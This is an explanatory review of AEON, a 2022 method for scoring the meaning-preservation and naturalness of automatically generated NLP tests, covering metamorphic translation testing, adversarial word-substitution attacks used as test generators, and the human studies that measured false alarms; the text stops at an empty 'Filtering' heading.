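# AEON and NLP software testing before large language models, from Michael R. Lyu's group

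## Why do automatically generated language tests need checking?

Many automatically generated tests of natural language processing (NLP) software, such as translators, sentiment classifiers and chatbots, have a wrong expected answer or contain unnatural English. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed AEON, a method for judging the quality of these tests, in *AEON*, their 2022 paper for the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA).

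The last author, Michael R. Lyu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has a background in software reliability, the study of how often programs fail and how to measure it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Mei-Hwa Chen, Lyu and W. Eric Wong on how code coverage affects reliability measurement, as an example of how engineers judge tests of traditional software. They add that coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs, cannot directly detect the faults they care about. A test with a wrong expected answer can run just as much of the program as a test with a right one. Lyu's group later turned to conversational software with BiasAsker, a 2023 bias test for chatbots including ChatGPT.

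### Tests without an answer key

A test case consists of an input and the output that the software should give for it. In a classification task, the expected output is a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the program's actual output is correct. A few lines of code can check the output of a sorting program, but language output usually has to be checked by a person, which is slow and expensive, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

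Translations are especially hard to check automatically because one sentence can have many correct translations, so a tester cannot simply look for a match. Collections of sentences with human translations exist, but He, Meister and Su (2020) point out in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* that most of them have already been used to train the translation software.

Generators of classification tests change a word or two in a labelled text and keep the old label. This works as long as the change doesn't affect the right answer. Huang and colleagues give the example "I do not like the movie", labelled "negative". Deleting "not" makes the review favourable, but the label is still "negative", so a sentiment classifier that correctly answers "positive" fails the test.

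A test generator turns an original text x into a new text x′ on the assumption that the true label stays the same, so that gt(x′) = gt(x). A false alarm occurs when the true label has changed, gt(x′) ≠ gt(x), and the program's answer F(x′) equals gt(x′). The program is then right and the test is wrong, but somebody has to read the report to find this out. If nobody does, and the developers add the test to their training data, they train the program to give wrong answers.

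Recycling a label is a simple case of metamorphic testing, a technique that doesn't require a correct answer in advance. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. One such relation is that sentences with the same meaning should get the same label. Engineers have used other relations to test compilers, databases and search engines. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, trace the technique's use on machine translation to a 2018 paper by Daniel Pesu and co-workers, whose relation used several intermediate languages. A second 2018 paper was based on the assumption that a small change to a sentence should leave the overall structure of its translation intact.

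### Three relations for translators

Structure-invariant testing assumes that similar sentences should get similarly structured translations. He, Meister and Su (2019) turned this assumption into a four-step procedure in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*.

1. BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it (a masked language model), proposes replacements for one noun or adjective at a time. The procedure keeps replacements of the same part of speech.
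2. The translator under test translates the original sentence and all its variants.
3. A parser converts each translation into a tree of grammatical relations.
4. The procedure counts the relations of each type in two trees and adds up the differences. If the total passes a threshold, it reports the variants farthest from the original.

In one of the paper's examples, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and also did so after "smart" was replaced with "cute". When "smart" was replaced with "tall", it produced Chinese that means "I live on campus, I am tall."

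The study tested English-to-Chinese translation on 200 sentences from CNN articles on politics and business. It found 64 faulty cases in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator. Of the cases the method reported, 69.5% for Google and 70% for Bing were real, counting a report as real when either the original sentence or the top-ranked variant was mistranslated. About three reports in ten were therefore false alarms. The share of real reports evidently also depends on how the tester compares outputs, since it was only 55% and 58.8% for a cruder version that compared the translations as strings of characters.

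In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (2020), Gupta, He and colleagues used the opposite expectation, that sentences with different meanings should not get the same translation. Their program replaces a word with a non-synonym, or deletes a word or phrase, and reports a fault if the translation stays the same. For example, changing "emerged" to "died" in "The South has emerged as a hub" did not change the Chinese translation.

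The opposite risk here is that the new sentence means the same as the old one, which makes an identical translation correct. Gupta and colleagues therefore consult a thesaurus and a dictionary service and drop synonyms, other forms of the same verb and words with the same stem. On the same 200 sentences, with Hindi and Chinese as target languages, they found 308 erroneous translations in Google Translate and 223 in Bing. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, averaged 56.6%, with 452 reports. An optional filter compares the two source sentences by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. With the filter on, precision rose to 100%, but the number of reports fell to 28, so the filter removed most of the correct reports along with the false alarms.

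Methods that let a language model choose new words depend on how well it chooses them. The 2020 paper by He and colleagues avoids the difficulty by inventing no sentences. It borrows the idea of referential transparency from programming, where a function should always return the same value for the same argument. A phrase, by analogy, should get much the same translation wherever it stands. For a phrase r in two contexts C₁ and C₂, and a translator T, the relation is

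dist(T(C₁(r)), T(C₂(r))) ≤ d,

where dist measures how far apart the two translations of r are and d is a threshold that the tester chooses.

Their tool, Purity, extracts noun phrases from published sentences and submits each phrase both alone and inside a longer text. It then counts the words in the phrase's standalone translation that are missing from the translation of the longer text. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly by itself, but when "Holmes in" came before it, the Chinese translation meant that Holmes's blood goes bad on the basis of a movie. On the 200 CNN sentences, Purity found 123 erroneous translations in Google Translate and 142 in Bing, with 79.3% and 78.3% precision respectively. The researchers also ran structure-invariant testing, which found fewer errors with lower precision. This fits the suspicion that invented sentences cause some of the trouble,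 but the difference could also come from how the two methods compare translations.

Lyu wrote none of these three papers. They are connected to AEON through Pinjia He, who worked on all three at ETH Zurich. By 2022 he had moved to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and was AEON's corresponding author.

### Attacks that double as tests

Most of AEON's test material came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. An attacker can alter an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a reader can see every changed word in a text, and one changed word may reverse the meaning.

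A word-substitution attack needs a way of choosing which words to change, a supply of replacements, and usually some constraints to protect meaning and grammar. Huang and colleagues used three of these attacks:

- GA draws on a word's nearest neighbours and combines replacements at random. It limits the proportion of changed words and the distance from the original, and includes a grammar check by a language model.
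- BAE picks the words that matter most to the program's answer and has BERT fill the gaps. It then checks distance and part of speech.
- PSO uses a search method called particle swarm optimisation and takes its replacements from a knowledge graph of word meanings. It has no constraints.

Their fourth generator, CheckList, is a method for testing the behaviour of language models rather than an attack. Marco Túlio Ribeiro and co-workers published it in 2020. The version Huang and colleagues used picks places in the text at random and applies fixed transformations, such as contracting "do not" to "don't" or swapping one named entity for another, up to a set number of changes.

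Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that attacks count as tests because the adversarial examples they produce can serve as test cases for NLP software. Attacks do have the same form as test generators. Both start from a labelled text, edit it, keep the label and look for a wrong answer.

The purposes differ, however, and this affects quality. An attack searches for an edit that changes the program's answer. If the program is a competent sentiment classifier, changing the sentiment is an easy way to do this, so the search tends to find any meaning-changing edits that the constraints allow. PSO, which has no constraints, turned "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" into "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork" and left the label at "negative". Constraints do not always help with fluency. BAE turned a customer's account of a trip for an oil change into "My gone to work this weekend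 to do an oil change".

### The 2020 re-evaluation

The nearest precursor to AEON, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), examined this weakness in two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. These attacks swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. Both had high reported success rates, and their designers said the edits preserved meaning.

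Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of the passage, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They asked about meaning because earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, and readers may call two texts similar when they differ by a single word, even if that word reverses the meaning. They set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

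The changes also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, an open-source checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. For example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". People shown a mix of real film reviews and TextFooler's versions could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

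The authors then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It demanded much closer similarity between the swapped words and between the whole sentences, with thresholds that they set through human studies, and it rejected any change that added a grammar error. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4 on all three sets of reviews. The attack's success rate collapsed:

| Reviews | Success before | Success after |
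|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Strict thresholds also reject some edits that a person would accept, and those edits might have exposed real faults, so not all of the drop comes from bogus successes. Still, a fall of more than 70 points on every set is hard to explain unless loose constraints had produced much of the original success. Morris and colleagues concluded that the models are relatively robust to this kind of attack once edits must preserve meaning and grammar.

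They also retrained a classifier on the generated examples. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 film reviews, and the strict version produced 825. The larger set slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy, and the smaller one slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

Morris and colleagues built their checks into a single attack, whereas AEON scores finished tests from any generator. Huang and colleagues produced their tests with TextAttack, the toolkit in which Morris and colleagues had implemented the strict version of the attack. Both groups found that many reported errors were false alarms. In the sample that Huang and colleagues had people check, the share was 44%.

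### Two later translation tests

Researchers continued to test translators after AEON, and their tests still raised false alarms. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues generates tests by pruning. Their program parses a sentence, identifies the core (subject, verb and object, for instance) and removes the surrounding modifiers step by step. The translation of the core should stay the same. In one example, Google Translate rendered "affecting" in "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie" with a Chinese word for "influence". The translation was correct once the program had removed "similarly", and the mismatch between the two translations revealed the error.

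With 1,200 news sentences, the method found 5,073 distinct erroneous translations in Google Translate and 5,100 in Bing, at 64.5% and 65.4% precision. For Google Translate alone, someone checking the results would have to read 33,205 reports, of which nearly 11,800 were false. A stricter threshold raised precision to 80.9% but left only 1,558 reports. Zhang and colleagues cite AEON in their related work as a way to evaluate generated tests, but two of them checked by hand whether each of their own generated sentences was valid.

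The other successor, *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023), attributes much of the problem to how the tests compare translations rather than to the test sentences. It analyses the causes of mistakes in five translation tests, including the three that Pinjia He worked on. For Google's English-to-Chinese translation, it attributes 48.0% of the false alarms in structure-invariant testing to comparing whole sentences at once. For Purity, 88.2% of false alarms arose because the tool matches words literally and so treats a synonym as an error.

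Their remedy is to compare outputs using word closures. A word closure is a small group of corresponding words from the two source sentences and their two translations. The method builds these groups with a word-alignment tool and some corrections of its own, then compares the meaning of the matched fragments. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real faults found, by an average of 29.9% across the five tests.

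This limits which false alarms AEON can help prevent. Comparing two labels from a classifier takes no judgement, so a false alarm there nearly always comes from a fault in the test text or its expected answer. But comparing the sentences a translator returns can go wrong even when the test is sound. Most of Purity's false alarms would have remained even with a perfect filter on its inputs.

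## How does AEON score a generated test?

AEON takes the original text x and the generated text x′ and returns two scores. Its SemEval component estimates how close the two texts are in meaning, and its SynEval component estimates how natural the generated text is. Neither component receives the label, the task or the tested program's answer, so AEON cannot check directly whether an expected answer is right. The user has to infer this from how similar the texts are.

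### Meaning: SemEval

A generated test usually shares nearly all its words with the original, so a measure that averages over the whole text barely reflects the one word that changed. Comparing only the changed words doesn't work either, because a word can have several meanings. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the BAE attack changed "after 100% charged" to "after 100% indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in. The two words are close in meaning out of context, since both can mean "accused", but not in a question about batteries.

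Mistakes of this kind are common. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 texts from PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words, 75.4% of them with a synonym for the wrong sense and 20.2% with a synonym for the right sense.

SemEval therefore compares each changed word together with its neighbours:

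1. It splits both texts into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.
2. It finds the positions where the texts differ by means of Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.
3. A pretrained language model computes an embedding for every token. The embedding depends on the surrounding text, so "charged" gets different numbers in a sentence about phones and in one about courts.
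4. Around each changed position, SemEval takes a small window of embeddings from each text and computes the cosine similarity of the two windows. It does the same for the two whole texts.
5. It combines the results into one score.

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The final score is

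Sim(x, x′) = 0.1 × lowest window similarity + 0.2 × average window similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity.

*Excision Score* (2025) divides measures of textual similarity into lexical, edit-based and semantic measures. Lexical measures count shared features, such as short word sequences. In these terms, SemEval uses an edit-based method to find the changes and a semantic one to evaluate them.

Huang and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying many combinations. As they gave the lowest similarity more weight, performance improved, then levelled off, and dropped when that weight came close to 1.

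TextFooler and BAE already compared windows of text reaching seven words to each side of a swap, as Chiang and Lee explain. SemEval's windows are narrower, and its term for the lowest similarity gives extra weight to the worst change in a text with several. But the whole text still carries 70% of the weight, so the windows only reduce the dilution problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long review has ten changes. Nine are harmless, with window similarities of 0.95, and one reverses the verdict, with a window similarity of 0.3. If the whole-text similarity is 0.95, the score is 0.03 + 0.177 + 0.665 = 0.872, just above the 0.87 threshold for sentiment analysis, so the test passes. With the bad change alone and the same whole-text similarity, the score would be 0.755, and the test would fail.

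The paper is inconsistent about the size of the window. The algorithm takes the embeddings from position i − 2 to position i + 2, which the accompanying text describes as five tokens, or three at the beginning or end of a sentence. A later passage describes windows from i − l to i + l and sets l = 4, which would make nine tokens. According to that passage, l = 1 worked badly because it could capture only part of a word, and values of 5 or more diluted the change again. The explanation for l = 1 makes more sense if l is the total number of tokens. In Python, a slice written "i−2:i+2" leaves out its last position and so holds four tokens. That would reconcile the two passages, but this is a guess. The instructions Huang and colleagues published with their code explain how to run the scorer on two files of paired texts but don't give a window size.

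AEON's printed algorithm uses the same position number in both texts. This works when one token replaces another, but an insertion or deletion shifts the tokens after it, so an implementation has to match the positions before it compares windows.

### Naturalness: SynEval

SynEval needs only the generated text. It hides one token at a time and has a masked language model, BERT in the main experiments, predict the missing token from the rest of the text. The model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and SynEval records the probability of the token that was really there. Once it has done this for the whole text, it computes

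Nat(x′) = 0.6 × lowest probability + 0.4 × average probability.

Ungrammatical and strange sentences are rare in the text such models learn from, so the models should be worse at predicting the words in them. Huang and colleagues did not use ordinary grammar checkers because they give no graded score and accept correct sentences that nobody would write. Checkers also miss plain errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

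The usual way to measure how well a language model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity(x) = [ ∏ 1 / P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]^(1/N).

Standard perplexity is computed with a model that predicts each token from the tokens before it. It is at least 1, and a higher value means that the model gave the text's tokens lower probabilities. BERT does not provide these left-to-right probabilities, because it reads the words on both sides of a gap. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) studied a substitute that hides each token in turn, has the model predict it, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. They tested it on pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable English. Scores from BERT and its relative RoBERTa identified the acceptable sentence more accurately than scores from GPT-2, a left-to-right model, by up to 3.9 percentage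 points. Predicting hidden words from both sides is therefore a reasonable basis for judging naturalness.

How to combine the probabilities is a separate choice, and here the AEON paper describes one formula and prints another. In their prose, Huang and colleagues say that SynEval uses the geometric mean of the probabilities, [ ∏ P(xᵢ | all other tokens) ]^(1/N). For a single sentence this is 1 divided by what Salazar and colleagues call pseudo-perplexity. The algorithm, however, computes the weighted sum of the lowest and the average probability. The two formulas can behave quite differently, as these invented probabilities for a sentence of ten tokens illustrate:

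| Token probabilities (invented) | Nat | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ten 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Nine 0.7, one 0.0001 | 0.252 | 0.289 |
| Nine 0.7, one 0.000001 | 0.252 | 0.182 |
| Eight 0.7, two 0.0001 | 0.224 | 0.119 |

The first improbable word lowers Nat sharply. After that, Nat hardly changes if the word becomes even less likely or a second improbable word is added, while the geometric mean keeps falling. The threshold for Nat is 0.21, so all four sentences pass. Any sentence with one word whose probability is near zero passes if its average probability is at least 0.525, because 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.21.

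A stricter threshold would also reject some good tests, because a word can be improbable without being wrong. An unusual name is hard to guess, and so is a word with several good alternatives. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "computer" and "laptop", which can fit the same place in a sentence, so each lowers the other's probability.

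Kauf and Ivanova mainly found the opposite error, in which a rare word gets a high score even where it is unexpected. BERT splits "souvenir" into three pieces, "so", "uven" and "ir". If a program hides only one piece at a time, BERT can guess it from the other two. Kauf and Ivanova recommend hiding the later pieces of the same word as well. This raised BERT's accuracy on the sentence pairs only from 84.2% to 84.7%, but the effect was larger in a collection of short sentences where BERT splits nearly a fifth of the words. They did not test AEON, but SynEval hides one token at a time, so it presumably has the same weakness, which would matter for attacks that insert rare words.

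### Thresholds and an example

To use the scores as a filter, Huang and colleagues keep a test only if both are above a threshold. The threshold for naturalness is always 0.21, but the one for meaning depends on the task:

| Task | What the program decides | Threshold for Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.87 |
| Natural language inference | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.90 |
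| Semantic equivalence | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.91 |

They set these thresholds by weighing the share of bad tests caught against the share of good tests lost. The thresholds differ because an edit that preserves the correct answer in one task can change it in another. For example, changing "home" to "cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the review positive. But in an inference test whose second text is "I went out for the movie", the same edit changes the correct answer from contradiction to entailment, which means that the first text implies the second. When the task is to compare two questions, even a small change in the meaning of one can change the answer, so it makes sense that this task has the highest threshold.

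Such numbers are meaningful only with the formula and embedding model behind them. For their stricter version of TextFooler, Morris and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.9 for the swapped words. They used other embeddings and applied each limit separately, so their 0.98 is not evidence that 0.87 is too lenient.

Huang and colleagues work through a film review that the PSO attack altered. The original is "The result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking", with the label "positive". PSO replaced "powerful" with "terrible" and kept the label. The new sentence scores 0.58 for meaning, far below the threshold of 0.87, and 0.22 for naturalness, just above the threshold of 0.21. AEON therefore rejects it as Inconsistent but not as Unnatural. Most readers would agree, because the sentence is good English but has the wrong label.

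With a single changed token there is only one window, so the lowest and the average window similarity are the same number w. If t is the whole-text similarity, the formula shrinks to

Sim = 0.3w + 0.7t.

If t were 0.9, for example, the window similarity would have to be at least 0.8 for a sentiment test to pass, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87. In a very long text, one word hardly affects t, so t is close to 1 and a window similarity of about 0.57 is enough.

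The same arithmetic casts some doubt on Huang and colleagues' claim that the window comparison is what catches "terrible" in their example. Unless the window similarity was negative, a total of 0.58 means that t was at most 0.83, so the whole-text similarity was already below 0.87. The embedding model's comparison of the entire sentences evidently reflected the reversal, and the choice of that model may matter as much as the windows do.

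### Similar meaning and correct labels

AEON measures similarity, but a tester needs validity, meaning that the expected answer is still correct. The two usually go together, but a test can have one without the other for two reasons.

Embeddings are an imperfect guide to meaning. Huang and colleagues report that BERT's embeddings of "reject" and "accept" have a cosine similarity of 0.846, and those of "Tom" and "Jack" 0.978. Chiang and Lee studied the problem systematically by replacing between one and ten words in news texts with synonyms, antonyms or random words. They compared the results with the originals using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a single embedding. Even with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms. Other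 encoders behaved similarly, and comparing whole sentences instead of windows raised the similarity further.

This is evidence for using windows, but it also raises concerns about giving the whole text 70% of the weight. Chiang and Lee did not test AEON, whose windows are narrower than theirs. They suggest using encoders trained to detect small differences, and SemEval could use one because users can swap its embedding model.

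Even a perfect measure of meaning would not show whether a test's label is correct. Changing "home" to "cinema" alters what happened but not the sentiment, so a strict filter would discard a good test. More rarely, a change can preserve the meaning but make the label wrong. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect. Task-specific thresholds can partly address the first problem but not the second, because the mislabeled test has high similarity to the original.

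### Use on translation tests

AEON's experiments covered only the three classification tasks, not translation. Its two scores would carry over to translation tests to different degrees.

SynEval can score any text in a language that its model covers. It would suit structure-invariant testing, which uses BERT to generate new words and may produce some odd sentences. It could also flag sentences that pruning has left incomplete. Purity's isolated noun phrases are harder to score, because a short phrase gives the model little context for predicting a hidden word.

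Huang and colleagues restrict SemEval to metamorphic tests that come with a pair of texts and an assumption about whether the change preserves the meaning. The tester discards pairs with low scores when the meaning should stay the same, and pairs with high scores when it should change. Pathological invariance tests for cases where the meaning should change, and its optional embedding filter already worked in much this way. The thresholds of 0.87 to 0.91 would not carry over to such tests, because Huang and colleagues tuned them for keeping similar pairs.

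SemEval could even harm structure-invariant testing. Replacing "smart people" with "tall people" deliberately changes the meaning, and the test assumes only that the two translations have the same structure. This test exposed a real error in Google Translate, but a filter that required similar meaning would tend to remove sound tests like it.

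## How well did AEON work?

When Huang and colleagues used AEON to filter reported errors, the share of false alarms fell from 44% to 26.2%. On average, AEON's meaning score agreed with human ratings better than ten other measures did, but the agreement was only moderate, and another measure did better on one of the five datasets.

### The human study

The researchers applied the four generators to five datasets, using 400 original texts for each combination of generator and dataset, which gave 8,000 tests. Two datasets are for sentiment analysis, one of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and one of restaurant reviews from Yelp. Two more, SNLI and MNLI, are for natural language inference, and MNLI's texts are more varied. The fifth contains pairs of questions from the website Quora. The researchers tested five BERT classifiers from Hugging Face, an open-source community, one for each dataset.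 The reported errors are the 3,262 tests (40.8%) on which the classifier's answer differed from the expected one.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 reported errors at random from each dataset and recruited 150 online workers, all native English speakers with a degree. Three workers answered each question about a test. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the two texts had the same meaning, and how fluent and natural the generated text was. They also did the classification task and rated its difficulty. A test counted as a false alarm if the label that most workers chose differed from the test's label. The study cost £300, so checking all 3,262 reports at the same rate would have cost about £2,000.

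| Judgement | Share of the 500 reported errors |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 71% |
| Unnatural | 57% |
| Both Inconsistent and Unnatural (implied by the other figures) | 43% |
| Neither | 15% |
| False alarm | 44% |

The 44% is a share of reported errors, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all generated tests. Nobody rated the 4,738 tests on which the classifiers gave the expected answer. When the right answer changes but the label doesn't, a competent classifier usually changes its answer and is reported as wrong, so mislabelled tests are probably more common among the reported errors than among the rest.

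The paper also misstates the number of real errors. It says that only 1,435 of the 8,000 tests trigger software errors, but 1,435 (44% of 3,262) is the estimated number of false alarms. The remaining 1,827 or so are the real errors. Both numbers are rough, because with a sample of 500 the true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from 40% to 48%, and because the sample gave every dataset equal weight, regardless of how many errors each had produced.

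The count may also include some real program errors in natural language inference. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a test is a false alarm only if the program is right. But this task has three labels, so the expected answer can be "entailment", the workers' answer "contradiction" and the program's answer "neutral". The test is then faulty, but the program is also wrong.

In the sample, 71% of tests were Inconsistent and 44% were false alarms, so at least 27% changed in meaning but kept a correct label. These tests make up almost half of the genuine errors, and a perfect filter for meaning would discard them all. Huang and colleagues put the share of Inconsistent tests with an unchanged label at 11%. That figure is too low to cover all such tests, but it would fit if they counted only the fluent ones.

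### Faulty tests in other studies

Two studies from 2023 support AEON's diagnosis, though neither tested its scores. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews of at most 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original's.

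The annotators also disagreed with the labels of 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points. Huang and colleagues asked people to label only generated tests, so their 44% has no such baseline. Taking the majority of three answers removes some careless mistakes, but it doesn't correct errors in the original datasets or settle the labels of texts that people interpret differently.

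Results also differed greatly between attacks. For the three of the nine that were also among AEON's four generators, participants chose the original label for 84.2% of texts from GA, 63.5% from PSO and 55.4% from BAE. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%. AEON's 44% therefore applies to its particular mixture of generators. Someone who tested a sentiment classifier with GA alone would probably see far fewer false alarms.

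Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether the label stayed correct. This is a good reason to look for the most harmful change in a text, as SemEval does, instead of measuring how much of it changed.

Generators that are not attacks also cause false alarms by producing faulty text. In *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023), Ji, Feng and colleagues built NLPLego, which reduces a sentence to its core and then restores the modifiers step by step, some with new words. They used it to test reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and question similarity, and had graduate students of English check the reported errors. In all three tasks, some false alarms came from grammatical or semantic errors in the tests. For example, one replacement turned "to date" into "to appointment".

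Even so, about 95.7% of NLPLego's reports were correct. This rate is not directly comparable to the one in AEON's study because the two studies used different programs and metamorphic relations. Still, careful generation can evidently prevent many false alarms that a filter would otherwise have to catch.

Ji and colleagues also ran CheckList, AEON's fourth generator, with a different set of transformations. On sentiment analysis, only 68.2% of its reports were correct for one classifier and 64.7% for another. About 90% of the failed tests added a negation, on the assumption that this would change the sentiment. Negating a plain statement of fact may not change the sentiment much, so the expected answer can be wrong even when the sentence is good English. AEON could not detect this problem directly because it is not given the expected answer.

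### Accuracy of the meaning score

Huang and colleagues compared SemEval with its rivals by how well each measure ranked the 500 tests, using two scores, AUC and average precision (AP). AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random wanted case ahead of a random unwanted one, so guessing gives 0.5. AP is calculated by going down the ranked list, noting at each wanted case what share of the cases so far were wanted, and averaging these shares.

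The researchers compared AEON with six measures of textual similarity and four of neuron coverage, which records the units that a text activates in the tested network. Coverage measures normally apply to a whole set of tests, so for two of them the researchers counted the units that the generated text covered and the original did not.

| Dataset | SemEval AP | Best rival's AP | SemEval AUC | Best rival's AUC |
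|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Yelp | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| MNLI | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Quora | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

SemEval has the highest averages, with an AP of 0.69 and an AUC of 0.75. The best rival averages are 0.63 for AP, from a coverage measure based on the most active units, and 0.69 for AUC, from the sentence-embedding model SimCSE. The 10% lead in AP in the paper's abstract is therefore relative, and the absolute lead is about 0.06. The averages in the paper's introduction (0.688 and 0.742) are slightly lower than those calculated from its table (0.694 and 0.748).

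With 100 tests per dataset, each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the 0.02 lead on MNLI is weak evidence by itself. SemEval's first place on four of the five datasets is more persuasive.

On Quora questions, the coverage measure beat AEON by a wide margin. It requires access to the tested network's internals, while AEON needs only the two texts, so people testing commercial software may not be able to use it. But comparing questions is also the task with AEON's strictest threshold, and the one on which SemEval ranked tests least well.

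AP is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on how common the wanted cases are. A random ranking scores about 0.70 if 70 tests in 100 are wanted, and about 0.30 if 30 are. SemEval's AP is higher on Rotten Tomatoes (0.92) than on Yelp (0.75), probably only because the Yelp sample contained fewer wanted cases. Its AUC, which does not depend on the share of wanted cases, is slightly lower on Rotten Tomatoes (0.82) than on Yelp (0.84). Huang and colleagues instead say that AEON and all its rivals do better on Rotten Tomatoes because its texts are shorter and simpler.

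It is also unclear which cases counted as wanted. The paper presents the AP as a measure of how well SemEval detects Inconsistent tests, but these were 71% of the sample, so a random ranking would average about 0.71. SemEval's 0.69 would then be no better than guessing, which doesn't fit its AUC of 0.75. The wanted cases were probably a little under half of the sample, because BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that hardly beat guessing (its average AUC was 0.52), had an average AP of 0.49. False alarms made up a similar share of the sample, but a different cut-off on the meaning ratings could also produce that share.

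The paper's third measure is the correlation between scores and human ratings, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. SemEval's correlation averages 0.91 and reaches 0.98 on MNLI, where its AUC is only 0.75. If its scores for individual tests followed the ratings that closely, it would rank nearly every pair correctly and its AUC would be close to 1. The rivals show the same mismatch; one coverage measure, for example, has a correlation of 0.90 on MNLI and an AUC of 0.56.

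A likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues grouped the tests and correlated the group averages, since averaging cancels out many of the errors on single tests. This is a guess, because their description of the correlation doesn't mention grouping, but it can be checked using the raw ratings they published and their script for calculating all three measures. AUC better measures how well AEON works as a filter, because a filter has to judge tests one at a time.

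### Accuracy of the naturalness score

SynEval was less accurate than SemEval, with an average AUC of 0.63, ranging from 0.58 on Yelp to 0.68 on Quora. Given one Unnatural and one natural test, it would rank them correctly 63% of the time. Its average AP of 0.69 is the same as SemEval's, but a random ranking would score about 0.57 on SynEval's task, the share of Unnatural tests.

The baselines for SynEval were also weaker. Huang and colleagues compared it only with the four coverage measures, which have no obvious connection with fluency and whose average AUCs were all close to 0.5. Even so, one of them had a slightly higher AP than SynEval on MNLI (0.56 compared with 0.54). Ordinary perplexity, which *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses to remove unnatural tests, would have been a more informative baseline. The researchers did try two relatives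 of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, inside SynEval, but BERT did best on average.

The claim that unnatural tests are common has better support. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. When they knew how many words the attack had changed, they picked out 52.4% of those words. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but 25.5% of those they found very clear. This fits the large overlap in AEON's sample between Inconsistent and Unnatural tests, since clumsy wording can obscure the meaning.

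The survey also supports Huang and colleagues' decision not to rely on a grammar checker. Participants who saw both versions of a text said the attack had added errors in 40.6% of cases, while the checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts.

Another of the survey's findings seems to conflict with AEON, which treats poor grammar and unnatural wording as a single fault. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%), and conclude that grammar is not a relevant criterion for naturalness. They may have read the answers backwards. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the 44.6% refers to texts that got a "yes", people were less suspicious of the grammatical texts, as one would expect, and the finding doesn't conflict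 with AEON.

### Filtering

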